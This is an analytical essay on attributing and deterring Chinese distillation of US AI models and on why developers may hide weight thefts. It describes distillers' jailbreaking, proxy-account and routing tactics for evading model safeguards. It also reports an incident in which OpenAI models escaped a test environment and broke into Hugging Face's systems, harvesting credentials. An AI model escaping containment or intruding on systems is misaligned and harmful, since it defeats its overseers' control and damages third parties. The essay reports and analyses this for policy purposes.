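If a failed accusation does the victim three times as much harm as a successful one does good, the victim should speak only when it is more than 75 percent sure that the attacker is vulnerable. A victim that is certain who attacked it may therefore still do better by saying nothing if it has no good way to punish the culprit.

The attacker makes a similar calculation. Suppose a vulnerable attacker gains b from an attack that the victim tolerates and loses d when the victim blames it. It should attack only if the chance of blame is below b / (b + d). An invulnerable attacker has no such reason to hold back. Because the attacker acts on its own beliefs about the victim, a government that can trace attacks but keeps this ability secret will not deter anyone with it. This is a reason to show some evidence in public, even at some risk to the source.

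For distillation, the attacker's vulnerability is the hard quantity to estimate. The threatened penalties included placement on the Entity List, a US Commerce Department list of organizations that exporters need a license to supply. The department often refuses these licenses. But the United States already restricts sales of its best chips to China, and Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had obtained such chips anyway. If he was right, being put on the list would hurt Moonshot less than a company that depended on legal purchases. Moonshot could be more vulnerable financially, because sanctions could scare off the investors it would need for its reported plan to go public in Hong Kong.

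The model also fits AI poorly in other ways. It treats the victim as one player, but Anthropic or OpenAI suffers the loss while the government decides whether to make an official accusation. Officials can gain from an accusation that does nothing to stop distillation, for instance if it wins votes for an export bill. That gain increases G and lowers the confidence needed to make an accusation worthwhile, so the government may accuse on weaker evidence than the victim would want.

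A victim also has more than two options. A company can quietly ban accounts or give suspected distillers worse answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommended subtly altering the responses they receive. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) observed that, now that the advice is public, legitimate heavy users may wonder whether their own answers have been downgraded. Finally, both players in the model can recognize an attack, whereas China disputes that distillation is one.

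### Deterring one suspect among several

Edwards and colleagues' game has a single attacker. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), by Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky, models a defender facing several potential attackers. Each potential attacker privately knows how much it would gain from an attack. The defender sees an imperfect signal, which may miss an attack, raise a false alarm or point to the wrong party. The defender then decides whom to punish, and wants to punish only the guilty.

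Suppose that the defender gains y by punishing the guilty party and loses 1 − y by punishing an innocent one, where y lies between 0 and 1. If the signal leaves it believing that a suspect is guilty with probability β, it should punish when βy is at least (1 − β)(1 − y), which simplifies to

β ≥ 1 − y

A government for which y is 0.3 needs to be at least 70 percent sure before it acts. One that cares more about looking tough, or less about acting against the wrong company, has a higher y and needs less evidence.

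The attacker compares its gain from attacking, x, with the extra risk of punishment. If the cost of being punished equals 1, it attacks when

x > P(punished if it attacks) − P(punished if it does not)

The threat of sanctions deters distillation only to the extent that distilling raises a laboratory's chance of being sanctioned. If a Chinese laboratory expects a 60 percent chance of landing on the Entity List with distillation and 50 percent without, the threat gives it little reason to stop. A chip rule that covers all of China has the same weakness for individual companies, because a laboratory that stops distilling still loses access to the chips. Such a rule can deter distillation only if Beijing is able and willing to restrain its companies in exchange for relief.

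A notorious distiller can also make it harder to blame others. Suppose a clue, such as a pattern in account records, points to the right one of two companies 80 percent of the time. If both attack equally often, a clue that points to company B means there is an 80 percent chance that B did it. If company A attacks four times as often as B, the same clue leaves only an even chance, because many of A's attacks will look like B's. The defender then becomes more hesitant to punish B, and B can attack more freely.

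In the model, better attribution can weaken deterrence. A new monitoring tool may catch more attacks whose source is hard to identify. If those attacks produce the same clues that used to point fairly reliably to one company, the clues become less informative and the defender punishes less often. Demanding too much certainty can also weaken deterrence. Suppose a government would have acted on a body of evidence that was 75 percent reliable. If its analysts divide the cases into a few that are nearly certain and many that are doubtful, it will act only on the first group, and the total risk to an attacker falls.

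Some improvements do help in the model, such as reducing false alarms or detecting more attacks without making the attackers harder to identify. Committing to a response in advance also helps, and the House distillation bill would be a step toward such a commitment. According to Just Security, it would require assessments of model extraction attacks, create a public list of those responsible and authorize sanctions against them. Required assessments would make it harder for officials to ignore attacks for diplomatic reasons, although officials could still choose whether to impose sanctions.

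Baliga and colleagues assume that at most one suspect carries out each attack, so evidence against one tends to clear the others. That assumption does not fit distillation. The US agencies accuse six companies of distilling over overlapping periods, and evidence against DeepSeek does not clear Moonshot. Baliga and colleagues also assume that the defender dislikes punishing the innocent, but an American official who wants tighter chip controls for other reasons may not much mind if a listed company turns out to have distilled less than alleged.

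### The White House and Treasury statements

On April 23, 2026, Kratsios sent the heads of federal departments a memorandum on distillation, known as NSTM-4. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), it described campaigns that used coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaking (wording prompts to get around a model's restrictions). Just Security quoted the memorandum as saying the government had "information indicating" that foreign entities were behind the campaigns. With this wording, the government claims to have evidence without disclosing its source or reliability.

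The memo argued that distillers could release products that appear to match American ones on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, ASIS International reported. That wording suggests the copies are worse than they look, which makes the memo's case about the harm somewhat awkward. Andersen, however, warned in September that distillation could close the gap. Both can be true if a copy is good enough for most paying customers but weaker on harder work. In that case, the main damage is to American companies' revenue, and the government would need further evidence to show that China had gained equivalent military or scientific capability.

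Kratsios also promised that the administration would work with American companies to identify such activities, according to an Associated Press story published by PBS (2026). The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* described this as a commitment to share intelligence with the companies. Sharing is sensible because each side has records the other lacks, but it makes later accusations harder to weigh. If Anthropic names a company after a government tip, and the government then cites Anthropic, both announcements may rest on the same evidence.

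In June, President Trump signed a memorandum directing the military and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster while protecting leading models from theft. It also barred vendors from disabling systems that American forces depend on unless the government approves, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. Because the government is a customer of the companies whose complaints it repeats, it has its own interest in their health.

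The most specific accusations came after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that officials were "finding watermarks" of American language models on many Chinese ones. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Eyes Sanctions Over Chinese AI Model 'Theft'* also quoted him comparing the models to counterfeit goods. He suggested that the government could impose sanctions, or require companies that deploy Chinese models to tell their customers. Sanctions on a developer cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that have already been downloaded, but a disclosure rule could apply to American businesses that run them.

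Bessent did not explain what he meant by watermarks. In AI research, a watermark is usually a statistical pattern that a developer builds into its model's text so that software can recognize it later. If officials had found such a pattern in a Chinese model's answers and ruled out chance, that would be real evidence of training on the American model's outputs. But people also use the word loosely for stock phrases, or for a model calling itself Claude, and a model can pick up both from ordinary web pages. Bessent did not name the Chinese models or the test, so his remark adds very little to the case against any particular company.

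Bessent also spoke of "hundreds of millions of hits" on American models. Anthropic's public counts at that point, from February and June, totaled about 45 million exchanges, and Google's added very little. He may have been using unpublished figures, counting something broader than exchanges, or exaggerating. Anthropic's much higher counts in September suggest that his number was not absurd, but listeners could not have checked it in July.

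The next day, Bessent wrote on X that both sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for distillation that amounted to theft (quoted in Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*). Kratsios accused Moonshot the same day, writing that "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3. A day earlier, on July 21, Bessent had said that the administration would look into the matter "in the coming days or weeks". The White House may have had information that Bessent was unwilling to mention on television, but the sequence does not suggest that a joint review had reached a finding.

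Of the four claims, Kratsios asserted access, actor and use. Chow wrote that he presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3, and researchers disagreed about whether there was enough time between the two releases for that to happen. Hamit reported that some experts questioned whether Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities. That objection concerns share, and Kratsios did not say in the quoted accusation how much Fable contributed. Moonshot could have added a modest amount of Fable's output late in training, in which case the accusation would be true and K3 would still be largely Moonshot's own work. The timing is therefore a better argument against the popular claim that K3 is a copy of Fable than against what Kratsios said.

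According to Business Today, Kratsios said that Moonshot had "likely" used servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips to train its models, but he did not qualify the distillation charge. If he chose his words with care, he was more confident about the distillation. This is only a slight reason to believe him, since a political statement can sound certain for other reasons. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations "entirely unfounded".

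### The evidence in the September advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on September 8 that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). It repeated, in stronger terms, a charge that Kratsios had made against Moonshot in a social media post seven weeks earlier. The agencies stated that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable data to train K3. A mistake would now do more damage, because the agencies' reputation among security professionals depends on such documents. The agencies have their own analysts, but their support for the claim doesn't show whether they had new evidence or were relying on the information that Kratsios already had.

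The advisory is most useful for its description of methods. SecureWorld reports that the agencies matched the distillers' tactics to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems, and described four groups of tactics that the catalog lacks. One is getting around regional and subscription limits, as StepFun allegedly did by pooling its employees' accounts and spreading sessions evenly among them. The others are using central systems to route requests across many providers, automatically removing identifying details, and choosing routes by price. A cloud provider can look for these patterns without accepting the government's claim about who was responsible.

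Some of the advisory's material came from the companies. SecureWorld notes that the advisory cites industry disclosures about networks of tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. The advisory also includes MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model, which Anthropic had described in February. Anthropic's post and the advisory probably rely on the same logs for that episode, so they would not be independent sources.

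Other details seem to come from the distillers' side, such as the allegation that they had systems for checking whether American companies were feeding them degraded answers. Intelligence agencies might learn this by spying. Anthropic might also see it in its logs, because it says several of the laboratories used Claude to build and run their training systems. The advisory's detail therefore suggests that somebody could observe the operations closely, but it does not necessarily mean that the government had its own evidence.

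The passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills but include no sample prompts, account records or counts of exchanges. Three of the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled by mid-2025 came out later than that: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 (August) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the end of September). At least nine of the twelve models on the list appeared after DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, so they cannot have helped train the original R1 or V3, which caused the alarm about Chinese efficiency. DeepSeek released updated versions of both during 2025, and the agencies may have meant those.

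The list for Moonshot has 18 entries, which CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reported as 18 different American models. But the list includes one model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and under its nickname, "Nano Banana". It also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive license in August 2025. Anyone may download that model and collect its answers without a fraudulent account, so it is not a restricted capability that a company could obtain only by deception.

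These slips show that nobody checked the lists carefully against public release dates and licenses, but they do not show that the central accusation is false. An analyst who copied model names from a distiller's own routing software might find one model under two names, so that kind of error would be consistent with good access to the evidence. Readers should give individual entries less weight than the general finding that the companies heavily used American models.

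SecureWorld points out that the advisory presents no direct evidence that the Chinese state directed the practice, and only infers that the government knew about it. CyberScoop nevertheless summarized the agencies as describing a practice that Beijing "tacitly" encouraged. The agencies claimed only that Beijing was likely aware of it, and a government can know about a practice without encouraging it. The difference matters for the remedy, because pressure on Beijing will help most if Beijing has real influence over what the companies do.

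The agencies also called DeepSeek's best-known figure, a $5.6 million training cost, misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 had already stated that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. Many people still misread it as the full cost of developing the model, so a correction was fair. But the agencies offered no estimate of their own, as SecureWorld observed. Their argument is a reason to think DeepSeek's true costs were higher, but it does not indicate whether distillation saved the company one million dollars or several hundred million.

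### Accusations without penalties

The administration was more willing to accuse Chinese companies than to punish them. In its April memo, it promised to explore ways of holding distillers accountable but announced no sanctions or listings. The Next Web noted that the memo came three weeks before a summit between Trump and Xi planned for May 14. Trump was expected to seek economic concessions on that trip, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He could trade an unfulfilled threat for concessions, whereas new sanctions might have prevented the meeting.

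The press reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, but that the administration had held the decision back to avoid friction with Beijing. If the reports are right, officials had already judged that DeepSeek met the standard for a listing, and diplomacy explains the delay better than doubts about the case would. The reports do not show that the panel accepted the distillation charge. The agencies' September advisory names only six companies, so a list of more than 100 can hardly have rested on distillation alone, and the panel may have had other grounds for including DeepSeek.

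Bessent faced the same conflict. He threatened sanctions in July and was due to represent the United States in AI talks with China in September, MeriTalk reported. The two roles are compatible if he meant the threat as a bargaining tool. China's Ministry of Commerce objected to this use of the issue, saying it opposed turning technology trade into a political instrument, according to a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

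The agencies published the advisory in the same month as the planned talks and an expected meeting between Trump and Xi. If the administration's only aim had been to protect the talks, it could have delayed publication. The advisory was something of a compromise, because it named the companies and helped American providers defend themselves but imposed no penalty that Beijing would have to get lifted. SecureWorld saw it as part of a broader administration push because the advisory refers to both the April and June memorandums.

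In Baliga and colleagues' model, a threat deters only if the attacker expects the defender to carry it out. A laboratory that watched the United States accuse its rivals for five months, and delay penalties around each meeting with Beijing, might reasonably conclude that a listing depended more on trade negotiations than on its own behavior. It would then have little reason to give up a useful source of training data. The administration may have judged that concessions on trade were worth more than this loss of deterrence. Edwards and colleagues' model allows for that choice, since a victim can rationally tolerate an attack when punishing it would harm the victim too much.

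The lack of penalties is also poor evidence about whether the accusations were true. A government would hesitate to impose sanctions it might have to defend in court if its evidence were weak, but it might also hesitate when its evidence is strong, to protect a summit or an informant. Officials who hold back to protect either one usually cannot say so without weakening their position in the talks.

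## Why a company whose model was taken may say nothing

A developer that discovers its model weights were stolen must decide whether to tell anyone. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the early 1980s, and they first concluded that staying silent should not hide bad news.

### Why silence should give a company away

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that people who can prove what they know generally gain nothing by hiding it. Suppose that every AI developer has suffered a theft, that investors know this, and that losses range evenly from zero to $100 million. If every developer kept quiet, investors would assume each had lost the average, $50 million, so those that had lost less would want to publish their figures. Investors would conclude that the rest had lost between $50 million and $100 million and would assume $75 million, so developers that had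 lost less than $75 million would want to publish too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the developer with the largest loss has nothing to gain by speaking.

Unraveling requires investors to know that each company has something to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, dropped that assumption, and Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, studied how the outcome changes with investors' suspicions. If investors cannot tell whether a quiet manager is hiding bad news or has nothing to report, companies disclose mild bad news and withhold severe bad news.

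A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Let p be the probability that a company knows of a theft. Measure the loss as a share of the worst possible loss, and let every value between 0 and 1 be equally likely. The company discloses losses up to some threshold t. Investors who hear nothing mark the shares down by the chance that the company is hiding a theft, multiplied by the average hidden loss. At the threshold, this markdown equals the loss itself:

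t = [p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)] × (1 + t) / 2

The part in square brackets is the chance that a silent company is hiding something. Solving for t gives

t = (1 − √(1 − p²)) / p

Since all losses are equally likely, t is also the share of thefts that companies disclose. If investors are certain a theft occurred, p is 1 and companies disclose everything, as Grossman and Milgrom found. Companies disclose the mildest 63 percent of thefts at p = 0.9, the mildest 27 percent at p = 0.5, and only the mildest 5 percent at p = 0.1. Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of closed frontier weights, so investors probably consider one unlikely at any given company. A developer whose weights were stolen can therefore stay quiet without much effect on its valuation. A rumor or a leaked memo raises p, which helps explain why companies often confirm a breach just after a journalist hears of it.

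A company may also stay silent because disclosure itself is costly. Robert Verrecchia modeled this in 1983, and Smith's Stanford course slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, present his model alongside Dye's explanation. In the example above, suppose that investors are certain of a theft but that disclosure brings lawsuits costing a tenth of the worst possible loss. The companies with the worst fifth of losses would then stay silent. The slides also note that these models are limited because they assume a company may withhold information but never lies.

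The theory gives a company a reason not to look for thefts, since it then has less to disclose. Dye's model treats the manager's knowledge as a matter of luck, but in practice a company decides how long to keep records and whether to pay for a forensic investigation. A company that deletes its weight-file access records after a week can plausibly claim ignorance, while one that keeps complete records cannot. Looking less also gives thieves more time, so a developer that values its weights still has a good reason to look. The temptation not to look is probably greatest after an ambiguous alarm, when the company can close the security hole and end the inquiry before anybody establishes what was taken. A developer with good monitoring may therefore report more incidents than a careless rival.

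### Listed companies that hid cyberattacks

Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, tested the theory on 276 attacks against 156 American listed companies between 2010 and 2015. They counted 143 attacks as disclosed because the company announced them before or when an outsider discovered them, and 47 as withheld because the company had known about them for at least two days before an outsider exposed them. In the other 86 cases, the companies treated the attack as immaterial after it came to light.

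In the month after disclosure, shares fell by an average of 0.72 percent relative to the market at companies that disclosed an attack first, and by 3.56 percent at companies that outsiders exposed. Two other measures suggest that the attacks companies had withheld were worse, though this evidence is weaker. Those attacks had an average severity of 4.92 out of 10, against 4.32 for the others. The companies' own estimates of damage were also higher, but only 32 companies across the two groups gave a figure.

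Amir and colleagues used the two price falls to estimate how suspicious investors must be before managers disclose an attack. They assumed that disclosed losses range evenly from zero to the threshold, which makes the threshold twice the average disclosed loss. Doubling that average, 0.72, and dividing by 3.56 gives about 40 percent. Without the assumption, the minimum is 20 percent. These figures measure how strongly investors already suspect an attack, not the chance that somebody will discover it.

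The same numbers allow a rough calculation of the second quantity. If outsiders discover a hidden attack with probability d, silence costs an average of 3.56d percent of the company's value, and disclosure costs 0.72 percent. Silence is then cheaper when d is below 0.72 / 3.56, or about 20 percent. This break-even point is uncertain. The 0.72 percent fall is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if disclosure cost nothing, silence would never be cheaper. But the withheld attacks were worse, so disclosing them would probably have cost more than 0.72 percent. The 13 withholding companies that gave damage estimates put the damage at an average of 1.81 percent of their market value. If disclosure would have cost that much, silence would have been cheaper up to a 51 percent chance of discovery.

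The sample contains no attacks that companies hid successfully, and those may differ from the ones outsiders found. The 3.56 percent fall in share price may also include a penalty for the concealment itself. Amir and colleagues tried to separate this penalty from the effect of the attack by comparing companies incorporated in states with strict and lax reporting laws. With that correction, they no longer found that withholding by itself lowered the share price, but the estimates were unstable and changed sign with the length of the period they examined.

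They also compared the publicly known breaches in each industry with totals that security companies had gathered anonymously. About 38 percent of breaches in the information industry had become known, roughly eight times the average, which implies an average of about 5 percent. Many of the anonymous victims may have been private companies, so the rate for listed companies could be higher. But the known breaches include those that companies announced themselves, so outsiders expose breaches less often than these figures suggest.

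The study is less clear about motives. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) says that companies usually call an undisclosed attack immaterial but that the true reason is probably fear of lawsuits. Yet high-tech companies, which the researchers used as a stand-in for high litigation risk, made up 22 percent of the companies that disclosed attacks and only 9 percent of those that withheld them. Companies can be sued over attacks they conceal as well as those they disclose, and high-tech companies may be better at finding intrusions. Law enforcement agencies can ask a victim to keep quiet during an investigation, but the researchers found no such request in any of the withheld cases.

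Managers' personal interests seem to have influenced whether companies disclosed attacks. Companies whose executives held an above-median amount of stock relative to their salaries withheld 33 percent of attacks, while the others withheld 23 percent. In a follow-up, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading in the withheld cases, and less where state law clearly required a report.

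About three-quarters of the attacks in the 2018 study exposed confidential information such as card numbers, medical records or passwords. Outsiders can discover such thefts when customers notice fraudulent charges or criminals advertise stolen passwords. A thief who runs stolen weights privately leaves no similar evidence. Outsiders are therefore probably less likely to expose a weight theft than most attacks in the sample, unless an employee talks or the thief releases a recognizable model.

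### What an AI developer stands to lose

A frontier developer's valuation depends partly on the belief that nobody else has its best model. News of a theft would make investors ask whether a rival could sell the same abilities without paying for the training. The actual loss depends on the thief, because an intelligence service that uses the weights in secret takes no customers. But the developer may not know who stole them, and so could not reassure investors.

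A company planning to sell shares to the public has reasons both to hide a theft and to disclose it. Bad news lowers the share price, but investors can sue if a US prospectus leaves out a material fact, which can include a theft that the company lawfully kept secret while it was private.

Business customers trust developers with source code, contracts and internal documents. A developer may keep these on different systems from its model weights, but a customer who hears that an intruder took the company's most valuable file will wonder whether its own data is safe. Regulators would also have questions. Leading developers publish safety frameworks that describe how well they protect their models, and a theft could show that those assurances were wrong.

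A confirmed theft would also strengthen the case for government control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that private laboratories were not equipped to keep their weights from foreign states and that the US government would eventually have to take charge. A developer that wants to run its own security therefore has a reason not to disclose a theft, though one that wants federal help against foreign spies has a reason to disclose it.

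The developer may not know what it lost. Training the model and serving customers both involve constantly reading the weights, so an intruder's access may not stand out. Investigators might establish that someone had a password that could open the weights file, but not whether the file left the network. If the outgoing traffic was encrypted, they can see how much data moved but not what it was. If the developer announced a possible theft at that point, it would suffer much of the harm of a real one, even if nothing had been stolen. Waiting for better evidence is reasonable if someone is still looking for it.

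These drawbacks help explain why developers complain about distillation much more readily than about stolen weights. When a developer says customers used fraud to distill its model, most of the blame falls on the customers, and American companies have used such complaints to argue for policies they favor. Disclosing that weights were stolen puts much of the blame on the developer's own security and makes new rules for developers more likely.

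A company can report a theft to the authorities without telling the public. Google said it quickly referred Linwei Ding, the engineer who copied its files, to law enforcement. The public learned of the case from an indictment in March 2024.

### The companies hit alongside Google, and OpenAI's staff forum

On January 12, 2010, Google announced that it had lost some of its intellectual property the previous month in a sophisticated attack from China. It said that at least twenty other large companies had been targets and that it was notifying them, which suggests that some did not know. Adobe disclosed an attack the same day, and the hosting company Rackspace confirmed soon afterward that it had been a victim. Press reports eventually counted more than thirty targets, most of which never came forward.

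Morgan Stanley's case shows how a secret of this kind can get out through a breach the company could hardly have predicted. In early 2011, activists broke into HBGary, a security contractor for the bank, and published its emails. Reporters found messages saying that the hackers who attacked Google had also hit Morgan Stanley.

Google had an unusual reason to speak, because the attackers had gone after the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. It used the same announcement to say it would stop censoring its search results in China. But it did not tell the public everything. The New York Times reported in April 2010 that the intruders had taken software from Google's password system, and the Washington Post reported in 2013 that they had reached a database of US surveillance orders. The first company to disclose an attack may still leave out the most sensitive part, sometimes for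 reasons a government would support.

OpenAI told its staff about its 2023 breach but said nothing publicly for about 15 months. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that executives also informed the board, so the silence was not one manager's cover-up. According to GZERO Media, employees worried that if a private individual could get in, a foreign adversary such as China could too. Aschenbrenner later sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign spies. When the New York Times published the story in July 2024, an OpenAI spokeswoman did not deny the incident and said that the company had dealt with it and informed the board.

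The executives' two reasons for silence deserve different weight. The first was that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data, which is true as far as anyone has reported. Most American breach-notification laws concern personal data, so this was a reason to think the law required no announcement, but it had little to do with the value of what the hacker took. The second was their belief that he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. This was harder to support because OpenAI did not tell the FBI, which was better placed to check. Both reasons could have been sincere, but relying on them left the company as the only judge of how serious the breach was.

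The case only partly fits Dye's theory. Investors had little reason to suspect a breach, so OpenAI lost little by staying silent. But the hacker got only forum discussions, so this may have been the kind of mild loss that companies would disclose under Dye's theory. OpenAI was also private, so it had no daily share price to protect.

### Hugging Face's early disclosure

By contrast, the model-sharing site Hugging Face published an account of an intrusion into its production systems on July 16, 2026, the same week it detected the intruder. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had entered through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and moved between internal systems over a weekend. The company had found unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not yet know who was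 behind it or which model powered the agent.

Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. If Hugging Face had waited to announce the breach until it could name the attacker, it might have waited much longer, because its announcement seems to have helped OpenAI work out what had happened. According to the timeline summarized in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face on July 16 whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On July 20, it asked for help canceling some Hugging Face credentials that its own investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already canceled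 them, and OpenAI realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

*OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) counts the delay from the weekend of the attack. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI did not know for most of that time that its models were responsible. This suggests poor monitoring more than concealment, although the timeline depends largely on OpenAI's account of what it knew.

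Early disclosure meant publishing facts that later needed correction. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that a technical report of July 27 added findings about customer content, and that Hugging Face later corrected the length of the attack and its description of the datasets. The first notice had said that the assessment was unfinished. Such corrections do not show that the original notice was dishonest, but a company that fears them can always find a reason to wait.

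Hugging Face had more to gain from speaking than a frontier developer would after losing its weights. Its users could act on the warning by replacing their access tokens, and much of what it hosts is public. *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024) reports that the company had also disclosed an intrusion in 2024 within days, while it still only suspected that the intruder had reached users' secrets. This record shows that a company can speak before it knows the culprit or the full damage, but it is weaker evidence of whether OpenAI or Anthropic would do so after a theft of their most valuable asset.

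### What the law requires a victim to report

Four sets of rules bear most directly on a theft of weights.

| Rule | Does weight theft trigger a report? | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Yes, if a company that reports to the SEC judges the theft material | The SEC and investors | The filing itself |
| California's SB 53 | Only if the theft results in death or bodily injury | The state Office of Emergency Services | An anonymized annual summary |
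| New York's RAISE Act | Apparently only on a similar condition | An office in the Department of Financial Services | An annual report from that office |
| EU code of practice | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No incident report |

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted its rule in July 2023, according to DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules*. A company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important, and it must make that decision without unreasonable delay. Copying a weight file clearly compromises confidential information, but the company initially decides whether the theft is material. A very large company could argue that the theft of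 one model did not affect its finances, because it still has its own copy and its customers still pay. That argument is weakened by the SEC's statement that harm to reputation or competitiveness can also make an incident material.

Item 1.05 does not apply to a private developer with no reporting duties to the SEC, and it did not exist when the hacker entered OpenAI's forum. A company that does file can leave out technical details that would hinder its response.

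The US Attorney General can delay an SEC filing that would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can last 30 days, then another 30, and in extraordinary cases 60 more for national security. Any further delay would need the SEC's approval. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had taken customers' call records, and the Justice Department twice approved a delay before the company filed in July. During those weeks, investors could not tell whether AT&T was silent because a delay had been authorized or because it had nothing to report.

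Banking associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to rescind Item 1.05. According to LexBlog, they argue that public filings conflict with confidential reports to other authorities. RANE's *The Uncertain Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Rules* reports that they also fear ransomware groups could exploit the disclosures. Their objection has some force while an intruder is still inside the company's systems, but less after the company has closed the breach. Repeal would also remove the only one of the four rules that makes a named company's report public.

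California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the developer of a frontier model 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their removal, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy a model and use it quietly for years, and the developer would not have to report the theft under that provision. If someone later used the stolen model to hurt people, the developer might have to report a theft it already knew about. California exempts these reports from its public records law.

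The bill that New York's legislature first passed went further, covering theft of weights that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Amendments in 2026 replaced much of that text with language modeled on California's, apparently including the injury condition. New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

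The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI has the broadest reporting provision, which lists the exfiltration of model weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories agree to file a first report within five days of learning of such a breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta did not. The underlying AI Act requires every provider of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but its definition of a serious incident concentrates on harm to people, property, infrastructure and fundamental rights. A company outside the code therefore has more room to argue that a theft with no visible harm need not be reported. Even when a company does report a theft, officials must protect confidential business information in the report.

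If a private American developer had its model weights stolen and nobody was injured, the AI Office in Brussels might well be the only one of these authorities to hear of it. The company could comply with every rule without the public learning of the theft.

### How to read a victim's denial

Silence is not a denial. Neither is "no comment", which many companies give as their answer to every question about security.

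A narrow denial, such as "we have no evidence of access to our weights", describes what the company knows. Its value as evidence depends on how hard the company looked and whether its records would have shown a theft. The denial is substantial evidence if the company logs every reading of its weight files and hired outside investigators, but very weak evidence if the company deleted its logs, even though the statement is true in both cases.

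In its July notice, Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets and applications, and that it had verified its published software as clean. Verification implies a completed check, while finding no evidence may mean that the check was partial or still under way. The statement about tampering also covers only changes to public material, so a reader could not infer from it that nobody had copied private files. Hugging Face did not claim this in the notice.

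A narrow denial can be accurate and still mislead. In August 2022, the password manager LastPass announced that an intruder had taken source code and technical information, and said that it had seen no evidence of access to customer data or password vaults. That may have been correct at the time, but in December LastPass disclosed that an attacker had used information from the first theft to copy customers' encrypted vaults. A developer that has lost internal documents but not its weights could mislead in the same way by denying that its weights were taken, since an intruder may be able to use the documents to find them.

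Some narrow statements are deceptive. In October 2024, the SEC fined four technology companies over their accounts of a Russian hacking campaign. They settled without admitting or denying its findings. The SEC said Unisys had described the risk of a breach as hypothetical when it knew of two breaches. It said Avaya had disclosed that hackers accessed a limited number of emails, but not that they also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage, and that Mimecast had not disclosed what kind of code the hackers took. A developer could similarly omit a theft by warning investors that someone "could" steal its models after someone already had.

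A company that issues a false denial says something it knows to be untrue. Hackers took data on 57 million Uber users and drivers in 2016, and Uber paid them $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Uber disclosed the breach a year later, under new management. In 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risks, which might cover a lie about stolen weights.

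These penalties make an outright lie riskier than silence, and a single document from an employee, investigator or hacker can expose the lie. A specific denial from a named executive in a securities filing therefore deserves more credit than an unnamed spokesperson's remark. The denial should state which systems and dates it covers, whether it concerns access or copying, and who checked. Ro Khanna has asked five developers for data on attempts to reach their model weights, and their answers would be most useful at that level of detail.

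## How the accused respond

The Chinese companies accused of distillation in 2026 revealed very little about what they had trained on, although they knew this better than anyone. Chinese officials responded more often than the companies did, calling the charges false, arguing that distillation is normal, and accusing American developers of doing the same.

### Flat denial

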